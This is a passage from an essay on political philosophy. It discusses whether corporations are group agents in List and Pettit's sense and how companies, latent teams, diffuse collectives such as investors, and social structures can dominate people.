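An older objection is that talk of what companies believe and want is only shorthand. The philosopher Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, called such talk "plainly metaphorical". Quinton says that when people describe the industrial working class as determined to resist laws against trade unions, they mean that most industrial workers are. On the same view, "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" means that its managers or shareholders intend to increase them.

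List thinks Quinton may be right about the working class, which has no procedure for deciding anything. But the translation is inaccurate for organised groups. If "the court holds that he is liable" meant that most of the judges think so, it would be false in List's example, where none of them do. The shorthand is accurate, however, for a company whose decisions all come from its chief executive, and there it is reasonable to treat the chief executive as the agent.

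A defender of Quinton could instead translate "the company believes the product is safe" as "the company's members have agreed to act as if the product were safe." This avoids the counterexample, but it no longer reports the members' own beliefs. It describes how they sustain the company's belief, much as an engineer might describe the circuits that make the robot go after bottles, and List and Pettit have no reason to reject it.

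Another version of the objection comes from company law and economics, where some writers hold that a corporation is only a "nexus of contracts" among investors, managers, workers and suppliers. A market is also a web of contracts, and nobody means it literally when they say that the market "thinks" bank shares are overvalued. On this view, we should not take such talk literally about a company either. Pettit replies that this is no better than arguing that animals are not agents because they are made of cells, as trees are, and trees are not agents. Whether something is an agent depends on how its parts fit together, and a company, unlike a market, has a structure for forming judgments, correcting them and acting on them.

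The phrase "legal fiction" can be traced to a document Pope Innocent IV addressed to the University of Paris in 1246, which described a corporate body as a *persona ficta*. Theologians generally took this to mean that it was only a pretend person, but lawyers took *ficta* to mean "made", so that a corporation was a real person constructed by human beings. Because a corporation had no soul, the Pope could not excommunicate the university, but courts could hold it to its obligations and punish it.

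Modern law separates business corporations from the people in them in several ways. Shareholders can sell their shares but cannot withdraw their capital, creditors of the company cannot pursue the shareholders' own property, and creditors of a shareholder cannot seize the company's. Pettit sets these rules aside because his argument applies equally to clubs and churches that lack them. Being a legal person is therefore different from being an agent. A shell company that exists only on paper is a legal person, but it cannot form judgments or act on them, so it isn't an agent on List and Pettit's theory. An unregistered association with officers, meetings and a budget may well be an agent.

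### Kusch on corporate persons

*Group Agency* goes further and argues, in a chapter called "Personifying Group Agents", that group agents are persons. List and Pettit divide earlier views of personhood into two traditions. On the "intrinsicist" view, something is a person because of what it is made of or what it is like inside. List and Pettit favour the "performative" view, on which persons are defined by what they can do, above all take on commitments and answer for them. A company that can borrow money, sign contracts and appear in court is a person in this sense.

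The philosopher Martin Kusch objects that this division misrepresents history. He thinks it conceals the legal and political battles over corporate personhood, which were often fought because money and power were at stake. He also suspects that people will always dispute the proper meaning of "person" as applied to groups, because they disagree about politics. If so, a definition like List and Pettit's is one more position in the dispute and does not settle it. Finally, he argues that their theory of corporate personhood makes no difference to what we ought to do, and that it is unclear how it helps anyone guard against corporate power.

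Kusch objects to the chapter on personhood, but his objections don't affect the three conditions for agency. Someone could accept all his objections, stop calling companies persons, and still hold that they are agents.

List's later work seems to support the complaint that calling a company a person makes little practical difference. List argues that companies are not conscious and so do not matter for their own sake. They should therefore have rights only where this serves human beings, and perhaps some animals. He applies this to *Citizens United*, the case in which the US Supreme Court extended free-speech rights to corporations. He thinks the decision would be justified only if it served human society, and he calls the claim that it does contentious at best. If a company's rights should depend on human interests, it is hard to see what calling it a person adds.

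### Pedestrians and strikers

Under the theory, many groups that affect people's lives are not agents. The pedestrians on a street, for example, have no shared goals and no way to form a common judgment. They can cause harm together, as in a crush, but List points out that treating them as an agent explains nothing extra.

Workers on strike are a harder case, since they share an aim, coordinate their actions and may put great pressure on an employer. List still holds that the agents are the individual workers, and he takes the same view of villagers who cooperate to provide something that benefits them all. Pettit gives a reason not to count such groups as agents. He imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but only for this purpose and in this situation. Nothing about the group determines what they would have done if there had been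 a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what those particular people would have thought of.

Workers who merely stay away from work together also have no settled way of deciding whether to accept an unexpected offer from their employer. A trade union has officers, meetings and rules for making that decision, and Pettit counts it as a group agent.

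## When a corporation dominates, and whom

The bakery chain is an agent in List and Pettit's theory, so it is the kind of thing that could dominate, but someone who dislikes its bread can walk past the shop. It dominates a particular person only if it also knows that it can interfere in her basic liberties, and if neither she nor any law or institution that protects her controls that power.

On List and Pettit's theory, a company is aware of a power when its records, officers or procedures represent that power in a way the company can act on. Most companies know that they can dismiss their staff, because they wrote the contracts. But a conglomerate might own both the factory where a couple work and the bank that holds their mortgage without any person or system in it having connected the two facts. Until the facts are connected, perhaps by merging two databases, the conglomerate cannot use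 the mortgage to keep the couple quiet at work. If a dominator must know its own power, the conglomerate does not yet dominate them through the mortgage.

### Employees, customers, suppliers and a town

Pettit says employers often have uncontrolled power over employees, and corporations over consumers. An employer who can dismiss people at will can heavily penalize them for speaking out or joining a union. The severity of the penalty depends on what the employee would live on afterwards, so welfare laws matter as well as employment laws. Pettit sets aside trivial penalties, such as being moved to a desk further from the window. A company that can do this has power over an employee, but she has little reason to fear it.

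Customers are usually safer because they can buy elsewhere. A shop that stops selling to someone withdraws an offer, and she loses very little if there are ten other shops. Where there is only one water company, its customers depend on it much as employees depend on an employer. Competition also doesn't stop misrepresentation from interfering with customers' choices. A car maker that conceals a brake fault does this however many rivals it has, and if no inspector or court would ever catch it, it has uncontrolled power over its customers.

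A supplier can become dependent after signing a fair contract. Suppose a grower plants all her fields for one supermarket, which then refuses to pay the agreed price because it knows that suing would cost her more than the crop is worth. Pettit counts the power to break a voluntary contract as a possible source of domination.

A town with one large employer combines several of these problems. Pettit distinguishes three powers by which a state could dominate its citizens, and they fit a company quite well. "Corralling" power keeps people from leaving. "Discriminatory" power lets the state treat individuals as it likes, even when their cases are alike. "Discretionary" power lets it choose, as it pleases, the rules it applies to everyone. In a big city, a company's workers can leave, which limits how far it can use the other two powers. In the one-employer town, leaving may mean selling a house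 that nobody wants to buy, which gives the company something close to corralling power. It can then use discriminatory power to withhold shifts from a worker who talked to the newspaper, or discretionary power to cut everyone's pay.

A town's main employer also has power over people it does not employ, such as the shopkeeper whose customers are all on its payroll and the councillors who would like to tax its plant. If the company says it will close the plant because of the tax, it is giving a warning if it would close because the plant would lose money, but making a threat, which counts as interference, if it would close a profitable plant to punish the council. If competition left firms no discretion, as some theorists claim, they could only give warnings.

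### The rotating managers

Suppose a warehouse company may dismiss its packers at any time without giving a reason. It replaces the site manager every six months. Every manager has been kind, and nobody has lost a job in ten years. Ruth, one of the packers, wants to complain to the local paper about the ventilation. She can do so only if someone lets her, but it is not obvious who.

There are three plausible answers, and they differ on what happens when the manager is replaced.

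| Who dominates Ruth? | What changes when a new manager arrives | What would end the domination |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | One master leaves and another takes over | Taking dismissals out of the site manager's hands |
| The company, through the manager | Nothing | An external check on the company, such as a law against dismissal without good reason |
| Both | The company's power continues, and the manager's passes to the successor | Checks on both |

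Ruth is no safer on a weekend when the manager's post is vacant, because the company could appoint someone on Monday with instructions to dismiss her. If only the manager dominated her, she would have no master that weekend, and would have had twenty in ten years. The manager who left on Friday no longer has any power over her, although he and his wishes have not changed.

If dominators must be agents, the office of manager is only the means by which an agent dominates her. The office explains how the power passes from one person to the next, but it is a set of permissions and duties, with no goals and no picture of the world, so it cannot use that power at will.

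The company is an agent, and it keeps its power during the weekend. If it wanted Ruth gone, it could tell the manager to dismiss her, and replace him if he refused. But calling the company her only master ignores the fact that the manager, unlike the muscles in List's comparison, has a will of his own. He might take a dislike to Ruth and dismiss her for reasons that head office does not share and never hears about.

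So as long as the manager can dismiss Ruth on his own initiative, both he and the company dominate her.

The company's power to dismiss Ruth is separate from her manager's, because it would remain even if head office took over all dismissals and the manager's power ended. A company's culture can have the same effect. In a passage of *On the People's Terms* quoted in Linger's *Resisting the Global Leviathan* (2017), Pettit says that an external check must remove or replace the option of interfering, or put it "cognitively off the menu". The warehouse company's habits may be so settled that no manager would think of dismissing someone for talking to the press. Those habits are external to each manager, but they are part of how the company makes decisions, and the company can change them. They may therefore free Ruth from the managers' power without freeing her from the company's.

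A manager can also dominate workers when the company does not. A company may have signed an enforceable agreement to dismiss people only for good reason, while the manager of a remote site drives out anyone he dislikes by giving them the worst shifts. Head office forbids this, but the company is at fault for never checking.

The nearest parallel in the literature is Pettit's discussion of the state and its officials. Kolodny thinks that only the people behind the state can be citizens' superiors. In his view, officials are not superiors if they meet certain conditions, which include using their power only for impersonal reasons and being accountable to the people under it. Pettit objects that Kolodny leaves it unclear whether a constitution must impose these conditions or officials may simply choose to meet them. If choosing is enough, Ruth's managers could do much to remove her inferiority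 just by behaving well, whereas republicans think that good behaviour would not make her any less dominated.

Pettit compares protective laws to antibodies, which make a person immune simply by being in the blood. A law against unfair dismissal would protect Ruth even if she had never heard of it, though she probably wouldn't write to the paper unless she knew about it.

### What rights should a company have?

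The company's freedom to dismiss Ruth at will is a legal right, and the law could take it away. List and Pettit think the law should give group agents rights and responsibilities only where this serves individuals, and that these rights should be more limited than those individuals have. A housing association that can own property and go to court can keep its tenants housed long after its founders have died. Giving it a vote in elections would bring no comparable benefit to anyone, and would in effect give the people who run it an extra vote.

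Being able to exercise a right is therefore different from having a claim to it. Briggs (2012), in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, finds support in the philosophy of mind for the view that group agents are fit to hold legal rights and responsibilities, but objects to List and Pettit's account of why granting them is valuable. *Why Moral Rights of Free Speech for Business Corporations Cannot Be Justified* likewise accepts that a well-organised corporation can exercise rights, but quotes the philosopher Adina Preda's warning that this does not imply that any such group "actually has moral rights".

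In *Group Agents and Moral Status*, Lovett and Riedener (2021) nevertheless argue that we can owe it to organisations to keep our promises or show gratitude, although organisations have no right to vote or to life. (This is Adam Lovett, not Pettit's co-author Frank.) They think a good explanation of this pattern must combine features of the members with features of the organisation, because neither can explain it alone. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a company has a right to hold power over its staff.

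On List and Pettit's test, the right to dismiss at will has to be good for people, and Ruth is one of them. The company might argue that it hires more readily when it can dismiss easily, or that its customers pay less. These considerations matter, but a republican will weigh them against the freedom of everyone who works there. A man who employs a carer in his own home can also argue that his own freedom is at stake in whom he lets into it. A company cannot argue this, because it has no freedom that matters for its own sake. The only freedom it can appeal to is that of the people in it.

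Jackson's *Corporate Autonomy* (2019) develops this kind of appeal. She argues that people's freedom to associate gives corporations a provisional case for legal rights, whether a corporation is a real agent, a collection of individuals or a legal fiction. But a corporation does little to serve its members' freedom if they have no say in its purposes. She concludes that corporations should have to show some internal democracy before they receive legal protections.

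### Can anyone dominate a company?

Suppose a conglomerate buys the bakery chain and can overrule its board on anything. The chain is a group agent under another agent's uncontrolled power, so it seems to meet the definition of domination. But republicans do not usually think that the chain itself has a complaint. In *Republicanism*, Pettit wrote that a dominated agent "will always have to be an individual person or persons", even when the domination targets a group. In his 2026 paper, he assumes that if the domination of collective agents matters, it matters because of its effect on the individuals within them.

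We can fairly treat companies as agents when they hold power but not when they suffer from it, because the two cases raise different questions. Ruth has a master if something with a will has power over her. Whether anyone's unfreedom is a reason to change the law depends on whose lives go badly, and a company has no life of its own to go badly. The bakers may have a serious complaint about the takeover if the conglomerate can close their shops on a whim. If the chain were only a shell company with no staff, customers or dependants, nobody would have a complaint on its behalf.

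*The Domination of States* (Gädeke 2016) argues that when an outsider dominates a group, its members lose control over choices they can only make together. The paper builds on List and Pettit's theory of group agents. An orchestra can choose to play Mahler's Fifth Symphony, and a state can choose to provide free health care, but no member could make either choice alone. Members of a dominated group may start to adjust their plans to suit the outsider, and they lose their standing as people who decide things together. All this can happen even if each of them remains free in private life. On Gädeke's account, the people dominated are always individuals, but they are dominated as members of the group.

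This is compatible with Pettit's 2026 statement, as long as losing control of a shared choice counts as an effect on individuals. Gädeke and Pettit disagree instead about which groups have a claim to non-domination. In his work on international relations, Pettit gives states a claim against outside domination only if they are fit to speak for their people. He thinks it would be "madness" to treat an oppressive state's external non-domination as an ideal, since that could license mass murder. Gädeke replies that dominating even an oppressive state also dominates its people, at least in their basic power to constitute themselves as a political community. She also denies that gains in individual freedom could make up for this, because she thinks that view treats domination as a series of separate acts rather than a continuing relation. She concludes that every state has a claim to non-domination.

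Her argument does not easily extend to companies. In an ordinary company, directors and senior managers do most of the reasoning together, so they would have the strongest claim to being dominated as members. Ruth would have little or no claim, because she never had a share in the company's decisions. Packers also normally lack anything like a people's power to found its institutions anew. In a workers' cooperative, where everyone votes on the budget, a hostile takeover would deprive all the workers of their share in decisions. The grower who supplies the supermarket is in a similar position if she runs a small firm with her family.

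Linger notes that Pettit includes multinational corporations among the bodies that can dominate states, and that Pettit thinks citizens are dominated when their state is. On this view, a mining company that can dictate a small country's tax laws dominates people who have never worked for it or bought anything from it. Linger adds that transnational power can also bypass the state and reach individuals, so protecting governments from companies would not be enough.

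### Does a voice inside the company protect people outside it?

List and Pettit assess a group agent's design by whether the group forms accurate judgments, whether its members have reason to behave as the design requires, and whether they have suitable control over matters that concern them. In *Group Agency and Egalitarian Corporate Structure*, Kwok and Li (2026) combine these criteria with findings from sociology and organisational studies. They argue that there is a "non-contingent relationship" between being a good corporate agent and having an egalitarian structure, meaning that the two don't just happen to coincide in some firms.

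Ruth knows that the ventilation is bad. If she could lose her job for telling her manager, she has reason to keep quiet, and if she does, the company goes on believing that the air is fine. Protecting her would make her freer and the company better informed.

A company that judges well and acts effectively may still dominate people. Eighteenth-century pirate crews, for example, often elected their captains but still robbed merchants. A better-organised company might even be more dangerous to outsiders, since it would be quicker to notice which suppliers could not afford to sue.

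Voting does not fully protect insiders either. Suppose the warehouse's two thousand workers elect its board. Together they have some control over general policies, such as pay and shifts, which limits the company's discretionary power. But Ruth has only one vote, and if her colleagues find her irritating, the board they elected can still dismiss her. Limiting the company's discriminatory power also requires rules that treat like cases alike and someone independent to enforce them.

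Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for democratic states that would suit this case. A citizen who loses out, for example when the government builds a prison near her home, should have good reason to think this was bad luck and not necessarily the result of ill will. A worker who loses her job in a round of cuts could apply the same test to her company. She would have good reason to think it was bad luck if the proper procedure would have led to the same result without anyone being hostile to her.

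Outsiders cannot apply the test in the same way, because they have no share in the procedure. *The Epistemology of Corporate Power* makes a related criticism of the "firm-state analogy", the argument that companies should be democratic because they resemble states. The article argues that the analogy fails to capture some of the most worrying powers of large companies, especially multinationals in international trade, and so misses important reasons for making corporate governance democratic. That conclusion is fair if democracy gives a voice to the people whom the trade affects, but much of the problem remains if it gives a voice only to employees.

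Walmart shows how much a corporation's conduct depends on who has a voice in governing it. According to Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen, in the 2023 collection *Wealth and Power*, the company had 2.3 million employees and 11,400 stores in 26 countries. They report that it lobbied against raising the US federal minimum wage, and in favour of a food-stamp programme from which it received about $13 billion in revenue, a significant part of it spent by its own employees. They also describe several ways it avoided tax, including the use of 22 shell companies in Luxembourg. If Walmart's employees had controlled its board, they would probably have ended the lobbying against the minimum wage. But they would have had much less reason to object to the tax avoidance, since the money saved could go into their wages, and no obvious reason to treat suppliers more gently.

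Jackson's theory allows for this problem, since she holds that rights based on freedom of association must be limited to protect people whom the corporation might harm. She thinks few corporations will easily meet the conditions. Many labour markets have only a few employers, so workers cannot simply leave, and corporate leaders keep a great deal of control. She suggests that corporations may need further safeguards, including individual rights within the company, ways of holding leaders to account, internal bodies that can oppose them, and a duty to give reasons. She answers the objection that all this would be too inefficient by arguing that a democratic company can still delegate decisions to accountable representatives.

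Some of these safeguards could include outsiders. The one-employer town might have a seat on the company's board, where its representative would learn early about plans to close the plant and could argue against them. But the other directors could outvote a single representative, and if the town could veto a closure, its power over the workers and everyone else with a stake in the company would also need checks. Inspectors and affordable courts would probably serve the customer with faulty brakes and the grower with an unpaid bill better than a board seat would.

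## Groups that are not agents: coalitions, teams and investors

A company can dominate Ruth because it is organised to decide and act. Her neighbours are not organised, but thirty of them could keep her from getting to work by blocking her door every morning. The police might clear the street, but they could also join in. If uncontrolled power to interfere is enough for domination, Ruth's neighbours seem to dominate her, and she and the other neighbours seem to dominate each of them.

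The political scientist Keith Dowding calls this the coalition problem. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that for any person at any time, "there is always a coalition of others" who could stop her from doing a given thing.

The problem threatens republicanism with what critics call "cheap domination". Republicans want the idea of domination to identify an injustice and guide the state in removing it. If everyone dominates everyone, the master is as much a victim as his slave, and no law could free either of them. The theory would then fail a requirement that Ingham and Lovett (2019) state in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, that a political idea of freedom should have "critical force without being hopelessly demanding".

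Republicans can't simply reply that such conspiracies are unlikely, because they don't accept that excuse for a kind master.

### Simpson's dilemma

List and Pettit answer that a group can dominate someone only if it is a group agent. The students in a lecture hall could stop their professor from teaching if they all chose to, but they cannot form a view or a plan as a class. Likewise, Ruth's neighbours are only a collection of individuals, none of whom can block the street alone.

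Simpson argues that republicans cannot consistently give this answer. They require citizens to control the state, and voting alone cannot secure that control, because a government might respect elections only when it chose to. Citizens also need the power to resist, by protest, disobedience or even revolution. But citizens are not a group agent, and no citizen can carry out a revolution alone. Republicans therefore already accept that unorganised people can hold a power together that none of them holds alone. Simpson uses the word "team" for people who act together in this way without being a group agent.

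Simpson then imagines a slave with three masters. None of them is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two together are. In one version, the first master is ready to attack and the other two refuse to help. The slave is clearly at the mercy of those two, since either could decide to help. In another, all three are kind. Simpson thinks they still dominate the slave, because he still has reason to flatter them and because only their good will stops them from interfering.

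Simpson's real-life parallel is a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. He is strong enough to fight off one attacker but not several. Suppose that all the villagers have sincerely come to reject caste. Only their own convictions stop them from attacking him. Simpson argues that if a master's moral convictions cannot free his slave, the villagers' convictions cannot free the Dalit.

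Under Simpson's proposed test, a group has the power to interfere with someone if its members would succeed if they all wanted to do so by acting together and everyone else's wishes stayed the same. Testing people one at a time would miss some powers. For example, if three officials must turn their keys at the same instant to launch a nuclear strike, they can launch one together, but none of them can do it alone.

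Republicans then face a dilemma. If possible teams have real powers, everyone lives under the power of countless possible teams. If possible teams lack such powers, the citizens have no power over the state, and the state dominates them. Being one of the citizens does not protect Ruth, since a gang can turn on a member who has as much say as the rest. Simpson concludes that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense, and that freedom always depends partly on other people's civic virtue, meaning their willingness to hold back.

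### What a group is able to do

Lovett and Pettit reply that some possible teams have real powers and others do not. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living along her route would be strong enough together to overpower her, though no one could do it alone. Suppose two of them are strangers who would each like to attack her and would welcome a partner. According to Lovett and Pettit, they still can't do it, because each must know that the other is willing, know that the other knows this, and so on. They also need an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. Neither can easily find out that the other is willing, because proposing an assault to a stranger is a serious risk in a decent society.

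Lovett and Pettit call a group a capable team if it meets these conditions and so lacks only the shared wish to interfere. Capable teams can dominate even if they never act.

Ingham and Lovett support this reply with a simple game-theoretic model. Two people can stop a third from doing something only if both take part. Suppose each loses 1 by taking part and gains 5 if they succeed.

| | Second person joins | Second person stays out |
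|---|---|---|
| First person joins | Each gains 4 | First loses 1, second gets 0 |
| First person stays out | First gets 0, second loses 1 | Each gets 0 |

Joining is the better choice for both people if each expects the other to join, but if each expects the other to stay out, both stay out and neither has reason to change. This remains true even if success is worth 500 to each. Ingham and Lovett conclude that a group can interfere only if its members would do so when they all cared enough about it. The model makes cooperation easier because both people know what the other wants. Strangers in real life usually don't know this, and each may hope that others will take the risk.

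This is a better answer than saying that conspiracies are unlikely. A kind master would only have to change his mind to interfere, whereas the two people in the park could both want to attack the jogger and still be unable to. Kolodny objects that their ignorance of each other's wishes is hardly an external check, and that such wishes tend to come to light. Pettit grants that the wishes may come to light, but thinks this shows only that domination is likely to arise. His answer is consistent with his view that nobody has a power they don't know about. If two people each hold half the combination to a safe and have never met, they don't yet have the power to open it, so their ignorance isn't restraining that power.

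Lovett and Pettit can then explain how citizens might control a government without dominating one another. A government's abuses are often public, protesters can expect others to back them, and civic groups and memories of earlier protests give them a plan. Someone who called for an attack on a randomly chosen neighbour would have none of these advantages, and the norms that encourage people to defend the constitution would lead them to oppose him.

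This reply depends on the target being chosen at random. A crowd that has no way of coordinating against an arbitrary person may still know what to do about a member of a despised minority. Lovett and Pettit accept this. In their example, an African American enters a café in a southern state in the early twentieth century, and every white customer knows that if one of them tells him to leave, the rest will help to force him out. They say that the customers dominate him, whether or not anyone tells him to leave. Their reply therefore shows that freedom from other people's combined power is possible, but not that everyone has it. Simpson's point about virtue also still holds in a weaker form, because the difficulty of recruiting an accomplice depends partly on how many decent people there are.

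The village well case is harder to settle because Simpson's description leaves open whether the villagers could still organise an attack. Villagers who took part in lynchings, or whose parents did, already know how to organise one. If they would act together as soon as they wanted to, they are a capable team and the Dalit is still under their power, however sincere their change of heart. The Dalit is free if anyone who tried to start an attack would now find himself alone and under arrest.

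The case of the three kind masters is also awkward for Lovett and Pettit, who admit that such a small group could easily find a way to cooperate and that the slave may have good reason to fear them. But they say that he is not yet dominated if the masters have not worked out how to act together; he only fears that they soon will. They add that the eyeball test applies only once we know that someone has the power to interfere, just as the disappearance of a child's spots is evidence of recovery only if the spots came from measles. Their position is consistent, but the slave would flatter his masters every day whether or not they had worked out how to act together.

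### The professor and the restaurant

Frank Lovett drew the line slightly differently in 2022. His definition of a latent team, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers both people who have already solved the problem of acting together and people who are just about to. The second group seems to include the three masters, if any defiance by the slave would prompt them to cooperate.

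The encyclopedia entry tests the idea with two examples of a person facing a room full of strangers: a professor in front of her students, and a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant hoping to use the toilet.

The students may all dislike the professor, but a student who charged the lectern would have no reason to expect the others to follow. They are a merely possible team, and the professor can safely ignore what they could do together. The diners in the restaurant are a latent team, because they can expect the staff and other customers to help remove the homeless man, and he knows they can expect this help.

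Ingham and Lovett offer a way to check this result. They ask whether anyone would behave differently if it became common knowledge that the people in question would never interfere. The professor would give the same lecture, but the homeless man would walk straight to the toilet instead of hovering at the door. If the knowledge would change what people do, the power matters even when nobody is likely to use it.

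A public bench would isolate the latent team better than the restaurant does. The restaurant's owner can have the man removed without any help from the diners, so the man already faces a power that List and Pettit's theory can explain. If passers-by would readily join in driving him off the bench, and no police officer would stop them, they dominate him although none of them owns it.

The difference between the two cases also depends on the society outside the room. The students probably think it would be wrong to chase out a professor, while the diners probably think somebody ought to deal with the homeless man. If students at neighbouring universities had recently driven out several lecturers, the professor's class would have a plan to copy and some reason to expect support. A latent team can therefore appear without anyone in the room having done anything. Social norms are not themselves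 the dominator, but legal rights against assault may do little to protect someone whom most people present want gone.

### Two factories and a fisherman

Everyone in a latent team is ready to act with the others. Jaarte argues that people can also dominate without this readiness. They may form what he calls a diffuse collective, whose members behave alike but share no goal or intention. The members need not know that the others exist.

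In his main example, Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, upstream from a fisherman, Bart. Neither plant's waste would harm the fish alone, but together they form a poison. Without consulting each other, Alice and Andy each tell Bart that they will stop dumping only if he pays the $1,000 monthly cost of disposing of their waste. Bart has no legal remedy and cannot afford to lose his livelihood. He needs to stop only one of them, so he pays one and loses $12,000 a year.

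Bart could ignore either Alice or Andy if that person were the only polluter, so Jaarte concludes that neither dominates him alone. They are also not a group agent or a team, so there is no domination on Pettit's theory. Yet Bart has to satisfy one of two people he cannot hold to account. Jaarte compares this with a case in which Alice and Andy are partners carrying out a single plan. Bart would have the same options and would be just as unable to stand up to them. Jaarte argues that if domination is bad because of how it affects the dominated person's standing, republicans should object to both cases for the same reason.

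By his definition, an identifiable diffuse collective dominates someone if its members share a "behavioral propensity" that amounts to uncontrolled interference with that person's basic liberties. They share a propensity if it would be rational for each of them, given what they want and believe, to respond to some event in the same way. For example, Alice and Andy would each dump waste if Bart didn't pay. Not every member has to act on the propensity, as long as enough would. The collective is identifiable only if its members' conduct also falls under a category that people already use, here pollution. This excludes the plants' customers, who help cause Bart's problem but aren't polluting the river.

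An agent-based theory can explain more of the river case than Jaarte allows. Suppose Bart pays Andy to stop dumping. Alice goes on dumping, so Andy could now poison the fish by starting again. If Andy knows this, he has uncontrolled power over Bart's livelihood, although he can demand only so much because Bart could pay Alice instead. Andy then looks like an ordinary dominator, as Alice would if Bart paid her.

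But this explanation fails if neither owner knows that the other's waste makes their own dangerous. It also fails in the situation Jaarte cares about most, where there are hundreds of polluters and no single one makes the difference.

### Capital flight

Suppose voters elect a government that promises to nationalise major industries, raise corporate taxes and strengthen unions. Hundreds of investors, acting separately, signal that they will move their money to a neighbouring country. The government foresees a recession and gives up its programme. Jaarte says capital flight played a central role when the French government elected in 1981 under François Mitterrand reversed many of its economic promises. He also reports that the threat of capital flight helped drive the tax cuts that most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, made between 1986 and 1990.

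No single investor in the example is rich enough to sway the government. Real investors sometimes form cartels and business associations, which may be teams or group agents. Jaarte assumes that the investors in his example do not, because he wants to show that they would dominate even without colluding. He is thinking mainly of people who could live comfortably on the income from their assets. According to figures he cites, the wealthiest tenth of Americans own 93% of stock market wealth.

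The investors fit his definition. They share a propensity to move their money when they expect a policy to cut their profits sharply. This propensity takes away options that voters and politicians would otherwise have, and nobody can make the investors consider the interests of people who would suffer. A recession also threatens basic liberties, because people lose their jobs and the tax revenue that pays for benefits shrinks.

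The threat to people's livelihoods also gives investors influence over politics. Jaarte compares this to a landlord who uses his power over a tenant's housing to control her vote, telling her to vote for his candidate or lose her home. Even if a recession would ruin only 30% of citizens, few could be sure of being spared, so most have reason not to vote for the policy. Jaarte doesn't think capitalism makes this unavoidable, since governments could restrict the movement of capital or agree on common taxes.

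The comparison with the landlord is weaker than it looks, because a landlord can evict his tenant for any reason, while investors who do not coordinate can use capital flight only to protect their profits. Suppose that a government bans private jets and cuts corporate taxes. Even investors furious about the ban would stay, because each would lose money by leaving and one investor's departure would not change the policy. By Ingham and Lovett's test, they therefore lack the ability to punish the government for the ban.

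If domination means depending on someone's will, this is a serious objection. Jaarte could answer it as he answers sceptics, by letting them call his cases "quasi-domination" as long as they accept that these are objectionable for the same reasons as domination. A finance minister who keeps reassuring investors behaves rather like someone trying to keep a master happy, although the minister has to reassure them about only one thing.

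### Does cheap domination come back?

Jaarte avoids the original coalition problem by counting only propensities that people actually have. Ruth's neighbours could all come to want to block her door, but they don't want to now, so they don't dominate her. He also excludes groups whose power over others is mutual. The majority in an election interferes with the minority, but each voter has as much power as any other, and those who lose may be in the majority next time.

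These limits remove most of the absurd cases, but some doubtful ones remain. For example, a small-town baker's customers might all switch to the supermarket if she raised her prices. They are identifiable as shoppers, they share that propensity, she depends on them for her livelihood, and she has no comparable power over any of them. Jaarte could answer that the baker's basic liberties are safe if she could find other work or live decently on benefits. That is a good answer in a rich country with a strong welfare state, but elsewhere customers would seem to dominate a great many shopkeepers.

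Counting only actual propensities also creates a problem. Suppose that Alice and Andy are both kind and would never dump anything, though no law prevents them. If they were partners in one company, republicans would say that the company dominated Bart, but on Jaarte's definition they don't dominate him as separate owners. Yet Jaarte's main argument was that it makes no difference to Bart whether he faces one company or two people who behave alike. He explains that only their behaviour unites the members of a diffuse collective, so without it there is no collective to hold the power. He accepts that this makes domination by diffuse collectives a kind of actual interference. His definition therefore leaves out unused power, which the kind master example was meant to illustrate.

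### Cordelli's doubts about investors

In *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, a 2026 lecture, the political theorist Chiara Cordelli doubts that investors form even a diffuse collective. Investors are not always disposed to act in the same way. Some would withdraw their money in response to a strict climate policy, but those who had invested in renewable energy would gain from it. It is also unclear who counts as an investor, because a worker's savings may depend on how well an asset manager does.

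Jaarte's account can accommodate the first point, since he attributes the propensity only to some capitalists and accepts that their political preferences often conflict. A climate policy would then face one set of investors, and a rise in corporate tax would face another, probably larger, set. But if the membership changes with each policy, Jaarte's conclusion that "the capitalist class" dominates everyone else is misleading. It would be more accurate to say that, for each of many policies, some group of investors can block it.

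The point about savings is harder to answer. Jaarte could say that a worker with a small pension is not a capitalist in his sense. But if her pension fund joins other investors in moving money abroad, some of the capital that leaves belongs to people the recession will hurt. It would be odd to count her among the dominators, since she may have no say in what the fund does. The fund's managers, in turn, may not be rich enough to live on their own investments.

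Cordelli adds that a shared propensity would not be enough to identify investors as "a governing agent". Jaarte can agree, since he aims to describe domination without a governing agent.

Her remaining doubt is about competition. She argues that if investors must seek the highest return or go out of business, other people are subject to the market, as the investors themselves are, rather than to the investors' whims. Jaarte considers a version of this objection in which patriotic investors keep their money at home, foreign rivals undercut their firms, and the recession comes anyway. He replies that real markets are seldom so competitive, and that capital flight can ruin an economy much faster than foreign competition can. Even if the timing were the same, he says, investors would still have caused the recession, just as a murderer is guilty even when someone else would have killed the victim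 a second later. He also thinks that a recession caused by capital flight conveys to citizens that investors are entitled to wreck the economy unless they get their way, whereas one caused by competition need not.

The reply about speed is the most persuasive, because a government with several years to adjust has options that a government facing a sudden crisis lacks. The comparison with murder shows who caused the harm, but Cordelli asks whose will people depend on. If investors can really choose whether to leave, her objection fails, and citizens have reason to demand that investors consider other people's interests. But if staying would bankrupt investors, persuading them to be more considerate would achieve nothing. Citizens would have to change the rules under which investors compete, for instance through the capital controls and common taxes that Jaarte suggests.

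## Domination by structures without a dominator

Competition can force an investor to move her money abroad, and it can force an employer to cut wages. If neither of them really has a choice, the people who suffer are not at the mercy of either. What happens to those people depends on a structure, in this case the market. Political theorists often call domination "structural", but they use the word for three different claims:

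1. Structures give agents dominating power. For example, a husband may have power over his wife because marriage law gives it to him.
2. No agent dominates except from a position that a structure creates. A man who merely happens to be stronger than a passer-by does not dominate her.
3. Structures themselves dominate people, even when no agent does.

Pettit and Frank Lovett accept only that structures give agents dominating power. Gädeke adds that nobody can dominate without a structure's support. Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, argues that the institution of slavery itself dominates the slave, and that labour law dominates the worker. These claims are easy to confuse because slavery seems to support all three. The law gives the master his power, he would find it hard to keep a slave without the law, and the law treats the slave as property whoever owns him.

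### The worker who needs some employer

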